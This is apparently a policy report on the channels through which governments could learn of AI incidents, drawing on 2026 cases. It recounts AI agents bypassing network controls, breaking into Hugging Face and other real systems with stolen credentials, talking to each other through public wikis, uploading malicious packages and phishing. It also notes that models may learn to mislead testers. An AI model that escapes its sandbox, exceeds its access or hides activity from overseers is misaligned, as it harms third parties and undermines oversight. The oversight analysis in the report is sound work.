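The tip entered police records, but the email that should have alerted staff went to spam, and nobody passed the tip on for investigation. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026) and told the police in early October. The detection delay was 72 days, and the notification delay was at most 11 days, since both sides had made the matter public by 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

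In a similar case, the US State Department received 20 incomplete visa applications from Anthropic's tests through its public website, one in May and nineteen in August. It had processed none of them when they came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The August applications came after Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that its models had reached real systems during earlier tests.

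Better security software would not have helped in either case, because the forms existed to take submissions from strangers. Even if a detective had read the tip, it would have looked like another unreliable tip from the public. Police forces and visa offices receive plenty of false or unfinished submissions from people, and they can hardly report each one as a possible AI incident.

The Medicare breach was a real intrusion, but it also came through a public page and involved far less activity than the attack on Hugging Face. Victims are much more likely to notice an agent that takes thousands of actions across many machines than one that runs a few commands and leaves, or one that uses a public service as intended but with false information.

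### Tracing an agent to its developer

Agent attribution means linking an agent to its developer, through either a mark the agent carries or records someone keeps. Without it, even an excellent victim report leaves a government unable to tell which developer to follow up with.

To mark an agent's traffic, the developer's systems could add a signed identifier to every request the agent sends. The website receiving the request could check the signature and record who sent it. This would suit the Philadelphia and visa cases, because Anthropic had given the model access to the internet and could have marked its outgoing traffic. The police website could then have labelled the tip as coming from an AI test, or rejected it. A mark might also have identified the Medicare agent, but only if someone at Services Australia had looked at the portal's logs.

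Marks would have been less useful at Hugging Face. The agents in that breach were not supposed to have internet access, and got it by bypassing the systems that controlled their connections. They then worked through third parties' servers and used other people's access keys. Anyone tracing the accounts in Hugging Face's logs might first have suspected the customers whose keys the agents had found.

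The records that solved the case had been kept for other reasons. OpenAI had the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face had a list of stolen credentials and the name of an OpenAI server. A government could make it routine to match a victim's records with a developer's. The victim would give an authority the traces an intruder had left, such as server names, account names and connection times. The authority would send them to every frontier developer and require an answer within a day. Each developer would need a searchable record of the outside systems its agents had contacted, including during internal tests. The three state laws do not require such a record.

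If Hugging Face had handed over the name of the OpenAI server when it reported to law enforcement, and OpenAI had answered a day later, OpenAI would have known between 14 and 17 July, three to six days sooner than it did. It could then have stopped the tests before the agents took over parts of its own infrastructure. This assumes that Hugging Face had already found the name, which is plausible given how quickly it analysed the logs, but not certain.

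Such a system would have several weaknesses:

- Victims may not want to share evidence that contains working passwords. Hugging Face saw it as a benefit of running its own analysis that no credentials left its systems. Sending fingerprints, short codes computed from the credentials, would reduce this risk.
- A model that anyone can download leaves no records with its developer. If the attacker had used one, as Hugging Face thought possible, every developer would have truthfully answered no.
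- An attacker could plant another company's server name to mislead investigators, so a match should start an inquiry rather than settle it.
- A developer that recognises its own agent has to admit to what may be a crime. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law, and Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company.

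Attribution also affects how a government responds to an attack. Schneier, a security expert, thought the same attack would have caused an international crisis if it had come from a Chinese company's model. Between 13 and 20 July, nothing Hugging Face had published ruled out a Chinese company's model as the source. An official deciding whether a foreign state is attacking needs to be able to ask domestic developers first and get a quick answer.

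### How the channel performs on the three tests

Affected organisations can alert the authorities very quickly. Law enforcement heard about the Hugging Face breach at most five days after the agents entered, while national officials took 92 days to learn of the Medicare breach. Had the authorities relied on OpenAI, they would have heard on day 9 if it had reported as soon as it recognised the agents as its own. Even if the breach had qualified for reporting, a 72-hour deadline would have given OpenAI until day 12, and California's 15-day deadline would have given it until day 24.

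But that comparison overstates the channel's speed, which should be measured by when an official who can act learns of the incident. Five days was soon enough to warn other platforms about an AI intruder, if the report reached someone who would do that. Nobody in government could have ordered the tests to stop before 20 July. The developer could in principle have been faster than anyone. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

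Reliability is much weaker. Of the four recipients described so far, only Hugging Face, which is unusually capable, noticed anything. An independent researcher, not Hugging Face, found some of the agents' earlier activity. Incidents that neither side discovers never become public, so these cases are not a random sample. The channel would also produce many false alarms, because human hackers increasingly use AI tools and their attacks may look the same to a victim. Its great strength is independence, since a victim that notices an intrusion can report it even if the developer has missed it or would prefer to keep it quiet.

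The reporting itself is politically quite feasible, because police forces and cybersecurity agencies already receive such reports and no developer has to open its systems. An authority could add two questions to existing forms, asking whether an AI agent may have been involved and what traces it left, and forward the relevant answers to a team that understands AI. California's mechanism for public reports is a weak substitute, because the state does not have to read them.

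An attribution rule would be harder to enact. Developers would have to keep more records and answer questions that could expose them to prosecution, and they would probably object that the rule didn't bind the makers of freely downloadable models in other countries. A voluntary arrangement might come first, such as a shared contact list with someone on duty at each developer. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed only one exchange about stolen credentials to connect their investigations, and the list would make the next such exchange quicker.

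## Reports from independent researchers and outside testers

Hugging Face detected the agents that entered its systems in July 2026, but an independent researcher found in September that OpenAI's agents had already probed the platform on 13 May. Such researchers work from public traces, so they need nobody's permission to look. They also have no failure of their own to hide, and could alert a government to things that both the developer and the victim have missed. Testing firms hired by developers see much more, but they depend on those developers for business. In 2026, warnings from both independent researchers and testing firms came months after the events.

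### The probing in May

The researcher was Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a 27-year-old in Bielefeld, Germany. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), he found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Others who reviewed the evidence agreed that this looked like an attempt to map the network or test it for ways in. They saw no sign that the attempt had worked, and neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that it was part of the July breach.

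Public projects on Hugging Face keep a dated history of uploads and the accounts that made them, which presumably let someone outside both companies reconstruct the activity. It was harder to show who was behind it, because the accounts belonged to other people. Tom Hegel, a threat researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said the hijacking and probing matched the known behaviour of OpenAI's agents "to a tee". Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed. Matching behaviour is weaker evidence than a server name or log entry, since another attacker could work similarly, but OpenAI did not dispute that the agents were its own.

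OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, described the theft of one user's credential to reach a biology-related file. The researchers thought the probing went beyond this. A company spokesperson disputed that OpenAI had left anything out, saying that the report had disclosed the 13 May event and that OpenAI had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. OpenAI may have reported the event without recognising its extent. The extent mattered to Hugging Face because a platform can deal with a stolen credential by cancelling it, but has reason to check all its defences after an attempt to map its network.

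An outside review of OpenAI's records did not settle the question. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the breach with the evaluator METR, wrote that nearly all the data it analysed came from 7 to 13 July. Its agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the attack on Hugging Face, which excluded the agents' activity in May. Wiedermann-Moeller had far less access but could choose which dates to look at.

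### Why the finding took four months

Wiedermann-Moeller discovered the activity in the week of 7 September, 117 to 123 days after it took place. For the first 69 of those days, nobody outside OpenAI had much reason to look, because the company did not reveal until 21 July that its agents had been breaking into other people's systems. It published a technical report detailing the agents' behaviour 36 days later, and his discovery followed within about two and a half weeks.

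Other researchers were searching at the same time, and on 4 September, Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen announced that they had found another message board used by OpenAI's agents. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were taking a web research test and were supposed to have only controlled internet access. They worked out that they could edit public wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages there to help each other with the test.

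The Nightingale Collective also found malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after the group found the activity. No self-reporting deadline would have helped in that case, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July breach. It would have given Hugging Face 59 days to prepare. A warning to OpenAI might not have been enough, because around 26 May its staff saw agents reaching the internet against the rules, and the tests continued. An alert to Hugging Face, or to an authority that could ask OpenAI what its agents were doing there, would have had a better chance of preventing the breach.

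### Gemini and the testing firm that kept quiet

Irregular, an Israeli company, runs simulated cyberattacks for AI developers to test how dangerous a model is before release. In one simulation, the model had to break into a fictional company. Irregular had given this company the same name as a real one, and had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

In May, Google's Gemini broke into three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case until it got in. In the other two, it used credentials from a public repository to reach protected systems. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it took no information.

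| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Gemini enters the three companies' systems |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its own test transcripts and finds three intrusions by its Claude models |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and the organisations affected |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the developers concerned |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces its incidents |
| Early August | OpenAI and Meta have confirmed similar incidents; Irregular will not say whether other clients were affected |
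| Later in August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 18 September | Google confirms the Gemini incidents after the *Wall Street Journal* reports them |

The discovery seems to have begun with Anthropic, a competitor of Google's, which started its review two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic alerted Irregular, which then told the other developers, so Google knew by the end of July at the latest. Fischer and Presta note that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Journal* asked for comment. Google says it contacted the companies involved.

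Irregular knew throughout this period that Google was affected. When asked in early August whether Irregular had other affected clients, a spokesperson said the company could not "go into further details", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* then said the company had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had made no public comment. Readers would have concluded that every affected developer had come forward.

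Irregular said it kept silent out of respect for its customers' own disclosure processes. It may well have signed a confidentiality clause too, since these are common in security testing, but nobody has published one. Even without a clause, a testing firm has a commercial reason to let its customers disclose first, because few developers would hire a firm that announced their failures before they did. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told regulators.

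The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also found in the summer of 2026 that a model it was testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had acted against real targets. The model had posed online as people who did not exist, inserted malicious code into a real software project and sent phishing emails to the project's developers. The institute published a report that named the models and gave the number of incidents and the times at which it detected them, and it committed to an independent review. The institute does not depend on fees from developers, and because it is a government body, part of the government knows about an incident as soon as the institute finds it.

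### What the tester could see

Irregular had the transcripts of the tests but did not notice the intrusions for about two months. It explains that the intrusions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of steps. The models are supposed to attack in these tests, so the transcripts are full of attacks and ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly all of them. Clients also typically want results within 48 to 72 hours.

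Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, was unimpressed, calling this "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". He has a point, because although it is hard to judge from a transcript whether an attack is dangerous, it is much easier to check whether a connection went to an address outside the test network. Irregular did allow internet access in some tests for realism, which makes that check harder but still possible.

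There was also confusion about who should watch the internet connection, and each party could assume that the other was doing it. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on testing procedures and safeguards. Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access when they did. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the model uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

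If a law had required Irregular to tell an authority within 72 hours of learning that a client's model had broken into a real company, the authority would have heard about the Gemini incident by about 3 August. That is more than six weeks before the public heard, but 64 to 94 days after the break-in, depending on when in May it happened. As in the Medicare case, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the incident.

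### The route from a finding to an authority

Someone outside a developer who finds a problem has to confirm it, decide whom to tell, and decide when to publish.

Security researchers usually confirm a software flaw by triggering it again. This also works for many flaws in AI models, such as a prompt that gets past a safety filter, but not for incidents. Nobody could rerun what the agents did on 13 May, so Wiedermann-Moeller's reviewers had to compare the traces with other activity already linked to OpenAI. Only OpenAI could check the finding against its logs.

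It is less obvious where to report a problem with AI than one with ordinary software. A researcher could write to the developer, which can stop the agent; the affected platform, which can fix the vulnerability; a cybersecurity agency, which can warn others; or a journalist. Wiedermann-Moeller's finding reached the public through Reuters within about a week, but no AI regulator had a recognised role in receiving it.

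Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose borrowing from software security to make this route easier. They recommend three changes:

- a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with rules of conduct for researchers, so that recipients can reproduce and rank what they receive;
- disclosure programmes at AI companies that accept a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules;
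- shared infrastructure that passes a report to everyone it may affect, since a flaw in one company's model often exists in others.

Irregular's faulty test shows why the shared infrastructure would be useful. One mistake affected the models of four developers. Anthropic found it in its own records, but the other three learned of it from Irregular, which had reasons to be discreet. A coordinator that had none of these developers as clients could have told those three and a government on the same day.

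A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers. Companies' terms of service often forbid probing a model's safeguards, so researchers who do so may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. In the United States, the Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law, but that policy does not bind the companies.

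A developer's safe harbour would have been of limited use to the people who found the incidents of 2026, because they were reading pages on wikis and software libraries rather than testing OpenAI's products. Their legal risk comes from checking what they find. A researcher who finds a stolen password in an agent's messages may want to know whether it still works, but trying it would mean entering a third party's system without permission, and OpenAI cannot waive that third party's rights. The safest course is to give the password, untested, to its owner or a cybersecurity agency, which is another reason for researchers to have an official contact.

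Reports of AI incidents also need a different timing rule from reports of software flaws. Software researchers often give a company a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it. Project Zero, Google's well-known security research team, normally allows 90 days. This secrecy makes sense while few people know about an unrepaired flaw, but an agent already inside somebody's network is exploiting the flaw now. Ninety days would also be longer than the time between the May probing and the July breach. A researcher could tell an authority immediately and still delay publishing the details.

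### Sixteen months at Volkswagen

An earlier case shows that regulators can take a long time to act on an outside finding even when they hear of it promptly. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust from diesel cars on the road rather than in a laboratory. In May 2014 they published results showing that two Volkswagen models emitted nitrogen oxides at roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit. Sixteen months later, on 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had broken the law.

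According to the EPA's notice of violation, regulators in California and Washington took up the findings when the study came out, but Volkswagen spent the following year blaming technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled the cars for a repair. California's regulator tested the repaired cars, found only a limited benefit, and ran more tests to find the cause. None of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. The company admitted that it had installed software to cheat the official test only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel cars without an adequate explanation.

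The university engineers could show that the cars polluted too much but not why, because the answer was in the company's software. Similarly, Wiedermann-Moeller could show what the agents had done at Hugging Face, but their instructions and the number of other sites they had visited were in OpenAI's records. An outside report is therefore most useful if the authority that receives it can demand the developer's records.

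Volkswagen's regulators could buy or borrow the same cars and repeat the measurements, and they could keep new car models off the market. An AI regulator would lack both advantages. The three American state laws do not require a frontier developer to get approval before it releases a model or tests one internally.

But much of the sixteen months went into establishing a violation, and a warning requires less proof. An agency that received credible evidence of probing at Hugging Face could have advised other platforms within days to check their own records, while still asking OpenAI for an explanation.

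### Searching before somebody complains

Most of the outside discoveries of 2026 followed an announcement by a developer. An organisation that searched continuously could find incidents earlier, but the best-known monitoring projects are not designed to do this. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents from news coverage. Its entry on Irregular's tests, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), is dated 10 August, eleven days after Anthropic's announcement. The entry lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not Google, whose case had not yet reached the news. Such a monitor is useful for counting incidents and spotting patterns, but it cannot give an authority its first warning.

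Researchers can also set traps for AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put deliberately vulnerable servers on the internet, with hidden instructions that a language model would tend to follow but an ordinary hacking program would ignore. They also measured how fast the attacker replied. In about three months they recorded more than 8 million attempted attacks, eight of which looked as if they might have come from AI agents. A trap can raise an alarm within seconds, but only if an agent happens to attack it. OpenAI's agents, which were looking for test answers, would have had no reason to visit a random server.

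A more targeted method would be to search sites like the wikis and software libraries. Agents that want to communicate or store files need somewhere public to write, and such sites usually keep a dated history of changes. A small team could check these histories for new accounts that post machine-like messages in bulk or upload oddly formatted files. The agents on the wikis were active for weeks, so even a weekly search might have found them during that time. Hegel has called on developers to release more data when their agents affect other people's systems, which would give the team better patterns to look for.

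### How far a government could rely on outsiders

Reports from independent researchers and outside testers have been slow so far. The public learned of the May probing about 18 weeks after it happened, and of the Gemini break-ins after 16 to 20 weeks. By comparison, news of the Medicare breach took 13 weeks to reach national officials in Australia. Routine searches could greatly shorten these delays for activity on public sites, because the evidence is there from the first day.

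They would not help detect activity that leaves no public trace. The Medicare agent's commands were recorded on a government server, and the false murder tip sat in police records. Gemini's password guesses would have appeared only in the logs of the company it attacked. Outsiders' findings are therefore a poor guide to the number of incidents. They overrepresent agents that write on public platforms, and a developer whose agents leave fewer public traces may look safer than it is.

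Hired testers can see what happens out of public view, but their evidence can be unreliable or incomplete. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, can give them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise this. The testing firm also decides what to publish. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that an outside reader could not disprove anything in Irregular's account, which gave no total number of incidents.

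An authority that invited reports from the public would also get many mistaken ones, and AI makes them easy to write. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-generated submissions.

Some reports will be accurate but come from people with something to gain. Wiedermann-Moeller used his finding to support a temporary slowdown in AI development, Von Arx belongs to a group that works on AI safety, and Hegel's employer sells security products. These interests do not make them wrong, and all three reached the same conclusion even though their interests differ. Matias and Zhang recommend strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest, which would let officials consider the conflicts without dismissing the evidence. An authority could also ask for the raw traces with every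 report and give priority to reports that a second researcher has checked.

Independent research is politically the easiest channel to open. It needs no access to a developer's systems, researchers are already doing the work, and a government could start by naming a contact and paying for a small search team. Companies may resist a legal safe harbour that covers attempts to break their safeguards, but the team can read public pages without one.

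A reporting duty for hired testers would be more contentious. Developers might respond by doing more tests themselves, where no outsider would see the results, or by hiring firms abroad. Irregular is already outside the United States. A state could avoid some of this by regulating the developer's contracts instead of the testing firm, and voiding any clause that stops a tester from reporting an incident to the authorities. But a tester that wanted to keep its clients might still say nothing unless the law also required it to report.

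## Notifications from cloud and data-centre operators

Frontier models train and run on thousands of chips in large data centres, and many developers rent those chips. The company that rents out or runs the chips, called the compute provider, knows who is paying, how heavily the chips are used and where their traffic goes, and it can switch them off. Several researchers therefore want compute providers to alert governments to dangerous AI activity. Most of their proposals concern very large training runs, which are not incidents. Providers can also notice rented machines attacking other people's systems, which is much closer to what happened at Hugging Face, but they usually cannot tell whether an AI agent is responsible.

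### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

"Know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar rules for American companies that rent out AI chips.

Their scheme starts from billing records. A provider charges by the hour for each chip, so it can estimate how many arithmetic operations a customer has used. For example, 40,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 35% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold in California's law. The provider would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of a threshold chosen by the government. Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would verify the company, its directors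 and the people who ultimately own it, and ask in general terms what the computing power is for.

The provider would then report "high-risk" customers to the US Commerce Department. These might include companies under sanctions, companies with unclear funding, and any customer that wants far more computing power than the leading models need. Orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team, so the report could arrive before training began.

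*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers secure the models they host, keep records that help investigators after an incident, check developers' statements about their computing use, and cut off customers that break the rules. It also suggests that a provider might disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, but acknowledges that providers cannot yet identify a misbehaving model without looking at the customer's code or data.

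Newer proposals keep the same basic design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require providers by law to report suspicious activity and let regulators inspect their logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have providers report each customer's total computing use to the Commerce Department twice a year. A run that finished in early January might not appear in a report until July. That delay is acceptable for enforcing export controls but too long for a warning.

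In December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, renewed his call for the US government to make cloud companies screen customers that develop AI and report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, has supported the idea since 2023.

### What a provider can see

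A provider gathers information from the moment a customer opens an account. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect most of the information a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme would need, because they use it for billing and maintenance.

| Information | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login times and locations | Who rents the machines | The customer may lie, or somebody may have hijacked the account |
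| Number and type of chips | Whether the customer could train a frontier model | The customer may use several providers |
| Running time | The most computing the customer could have done | Some chips may have been idle, and one total can cover many jobs |
| Power use and chip activity | Whether the work looks like training or everyday use of a model | The customer can disguise the pattern, at some cost in speed |
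| Network traffic | Which outside systems the machines contact, when, and how much data they exchange | An attack can look like ordinary web browsing |
| Abuse complaints | That a rented machine attacked somebody | Complaints may be false, late or never sent |

Abuse complaints deserve more attention than they get in the know-your-customer (KYC) proposals. Every machine on the internet connects from a numerical address, and public registers list which company controls each block of addresses. A victim can look up which company controls the attacker's address and send it extracts from the victim's logs. The company can then work out which customer was using the address at the time.

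The provider normally cannot see the prompts that an agent receives, the model's weights or the model's written reasoning. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except when the law compels them to or when they must do so to keep the service running. Some also sell "confidential computing", which encrypts data while the chip is using it, so that even the provider cannot read it.

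Nor can the provider see an agent's purpose, so it usually cannot tell a control incident from a crime or an authorised security test.

A cloud company that sells access to a ready-made model is better placed, because its systems process the prompts. But *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the company would have to check a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software, instead of long jobs from a few customers.

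Machine learning can help a provider recognise what kind of job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues describe a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs on which machine-learning programs told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of equipment, so accuracy in a commercial data centre might be lower. Even 95% may not be good enough, because a program that wrongly flagged 5% of 10,000 harmless jobs would produce 500 false alarms, each of which could put an innocent customer under investigation.

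### Training runs and attacks

Knowing about a very large training run helps a government see which companies may soon have more capable models and check whether they have complied with safety rules. But developers plan these runs, so a notification of one does not mean that anything has gone wrong. For example, a report in June 2026 that OpenAI was using an enormous number of chips would have been unsurprising, and it would not have mentioned Medicare.

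Malicious traffic from rented machines is much more like an incident. A machine may start probing thousands of addresses for weaknesses, guessing passwords, or copying large amounts of data from a system it has never contacted. Security software can flag this within minutes, and the provider can disconnect the machine without knowing the cause.

Notification by cloud and data-centre operators works best for noisy attacks. A provider watching the Medicare breach from outside would have seen only a computer visiting a government website. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents worked partly from third parties' servers, so a host might have identified the wrong customer.

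Providers could also look for sudden increases in the computing power that customers use to run models, since an agent searching for security flaws may need a lot of it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that such use is unlikely to stand out. Ordinary customers also run agents for hours on hard problems, and the more they do so, the less unusual a rogue agent will look.

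Identity checks could alert operators to an agent that escaped its developer's control and tried to rent machines to run copies of itself. Egan and Heim note that checking whether a new customer is a real legal entity could stop such an attempt. The check would be less effective if the agent took over an existing account, as OpenAI's agents did on Hugging Face, or ran on computers that aren't rented.

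### The unfinished American rule

The United States came close to requiring cloud companies to report training runs. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were using rented American machines. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers that trained large models.

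The department combined the two in a January 2024 draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the draft required all US providers and their foreign resellers to set up written programmes for identifying foreign customers. A provider that knew a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity would also have to tell the department within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it.

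The industry objected to the breadth of the draft rule. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, argued that the definition of a covered cloud service had no "coherent and rational scope" and that the rule gave too little guidance on what counts as an adequate identity check. Even a small web-hosting company that owned no AI chips would have had to verify its foreign customers.

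Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected a final rule by the end of that year, but the Department of Commerce did not issue one. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but his own 2021 order still supports the identity checks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a text from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. There is no sign that the department has finalised it since, and Smith's continued calls for a mandate suggest that it has not.

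The government has instead turned to export controls. In November 2026 the department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

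Data-centre operators will now have to find out where their large customers, and those customers' parent companies, are headquartered. This is a form of know-your-customer (KYC) check, but it does not require anyone to report an incident. Neither the 2024 draft nor the 2026 rule would have produced a warning about the Medicare or Hugging Face breaches, because OpenAI is an American company.

### What the law lets a provider disclose

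A US provider that detects an attack may not be allowed to tell the government everything it knows. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer computing or communication services to the public from voluntarily disclosing the contents of customers' communications, except in circumstances the Act lists. It also limits when they can give the government other customer records, such as names and connection times.

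An emergency exception lets a provider disclose both contents and records if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. An agent interfering with hospital equipment would qualify, but one copying files from a statistics portal almost certainly would not. The American exception therefore has much the same gap as the state reporting laws. It also permits disclosure but does not require it, and a cautious lawyer may advise waiting for a court order.

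The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring a hosting company to inform the authorities promptly when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Again, a break-in that threatened only data would not be covered.

The American restrictions have exceptions. A provider can disclose information to protect its own rights and property, for example if the agent attacks the provider. It can also give customer records, though not contents, to somebody outside government. A host could therefore tell a victim which customer was behind an attack in circumstances where it could not tell the police, although its contracts may forbid both. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also allowed companies to share technical signs of an attack with the government despite other privacy laws. Congress wrote it to expire in 2025 and then extended it for short periods,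 so it would be an unreliable basis for a permanent reporting channel.

In June 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes one of the sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, saying it would give companies "the legal clarity they need". The bill is meant to catch foreign adversaries that rent American chips, so it may not help when an incident involves an American developer's agent.

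Consent would be a simpler solution for frontier developers, because the 1986 act lets a provider disclose information if its customer consents. A state or Congress could require every frontier developer to give that consent in its hosting contracts, limited to evidence that its machines had attacked an outside system. The provider could then report without waiting for an emergency or reading any prompts.

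### Two banking rules

US banks have been subject to both a narrow duty to report disruptions and a broad duty to report suspicions. Either could serve as a model for compute providers.

| | Service provider's notice of disruption | Suspicious activity report |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | A company that supplies services to banks, such as data processing | The bank |
| Trigger | A computer-security incident that has materially disrupted service, or probably will, for at least four hours | A transaction, usually of $5,000 or more, that the bank suspects involves a crime |
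| Deadline | As soon as possible after the company determines that this has happened | 30 days after detection, or 60 if the bank cannot identify a suspect; urgent cases also need an immediate phone call |
| Recipient | A contact named by each affected bank | The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) |
| Does the customer find out? | Yes, because the bank is the customer | No, because telling the customer is illegal |

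The disruption rule has applied since 2022. A bank must separately tell its regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours of determining that the incident qualifies. The service provider only has to report the disruption of its own service to somebody who can act on it, without deciding whether a crime has taken place or what the disruption means for the financial system. Naming the contact in advance prevents the kind of delay that occurred when OpenAI wrote to a public inbox in Australia.

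Deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report takes much more judgement, and banks have strong reasons to file too many. A bank that fails to report a money launderer may face a large fine, while one that reports an innocent customer is legally protected and the customer never finds out. Banks therefore often file reports to protect themselves, which is known as defensive filing. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. According to Egan and Heim, FinCEN's 2024 budget funded 350 staff. If those staff had to read every report themselves, each would read about 50 every working day.

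Police and other agencies can search the database of banks' suspicious activity reports, so a report that looks worthless today may help an investigation years later. But a database that investigators search later is a poor way to alert them quickly. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. The institute wants lighter rules, and follow-up requests do not capture every use of a report, but even if the figure were several times higher, most reports would have led to no immediate action.

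Weak enforcement leads to too few reports. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the first American bank-reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. A government that fines cloud companies for failing to report should expect many more reports, including many it doesn't need.

A duty modelled on the disruption rule would work better for AI incidents. A provider would have to report once it had confirmed that machines rented by a frontier developer had attacked an outside system, either from its own security tools or from a complaint that matched its logs. It would tell the developer and the authority at the same time. Secrecy makes sense for reports of money laundering, but it would be harmful here because the developer is usually the one that can stop its agent and explain what the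 agent was doing.

Requiring cloud providers to report only attacks from frontier developers' machines would keep the number of reports small, but it would miss an agent working from somebody else's server. Extending the duty to every customer would cover that case, but the authority would receive reports of ordinary hacking from every large cloud company in the country. A reasonable compromise would require providers to report attacks from frontier developers' machines automatically and to answer quickly when an authority asks about any other customer.

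### Independence and evasion

Some of the largest developers run their own data centres. Google trains and runs its models on its own machines, so a rule that applied only to rented chips would not cover it. Both KYC papers propose extending the duties to companies that use their own chips, which Egan and Heim expect to require new legal authority. This would formally close the loophole, but the reports would still come from the developer. They would have some value, because the engineers who run the network may notice an attack before the researchers who run the agent do, and the law could require the engineers to report it without the researchers' approval.

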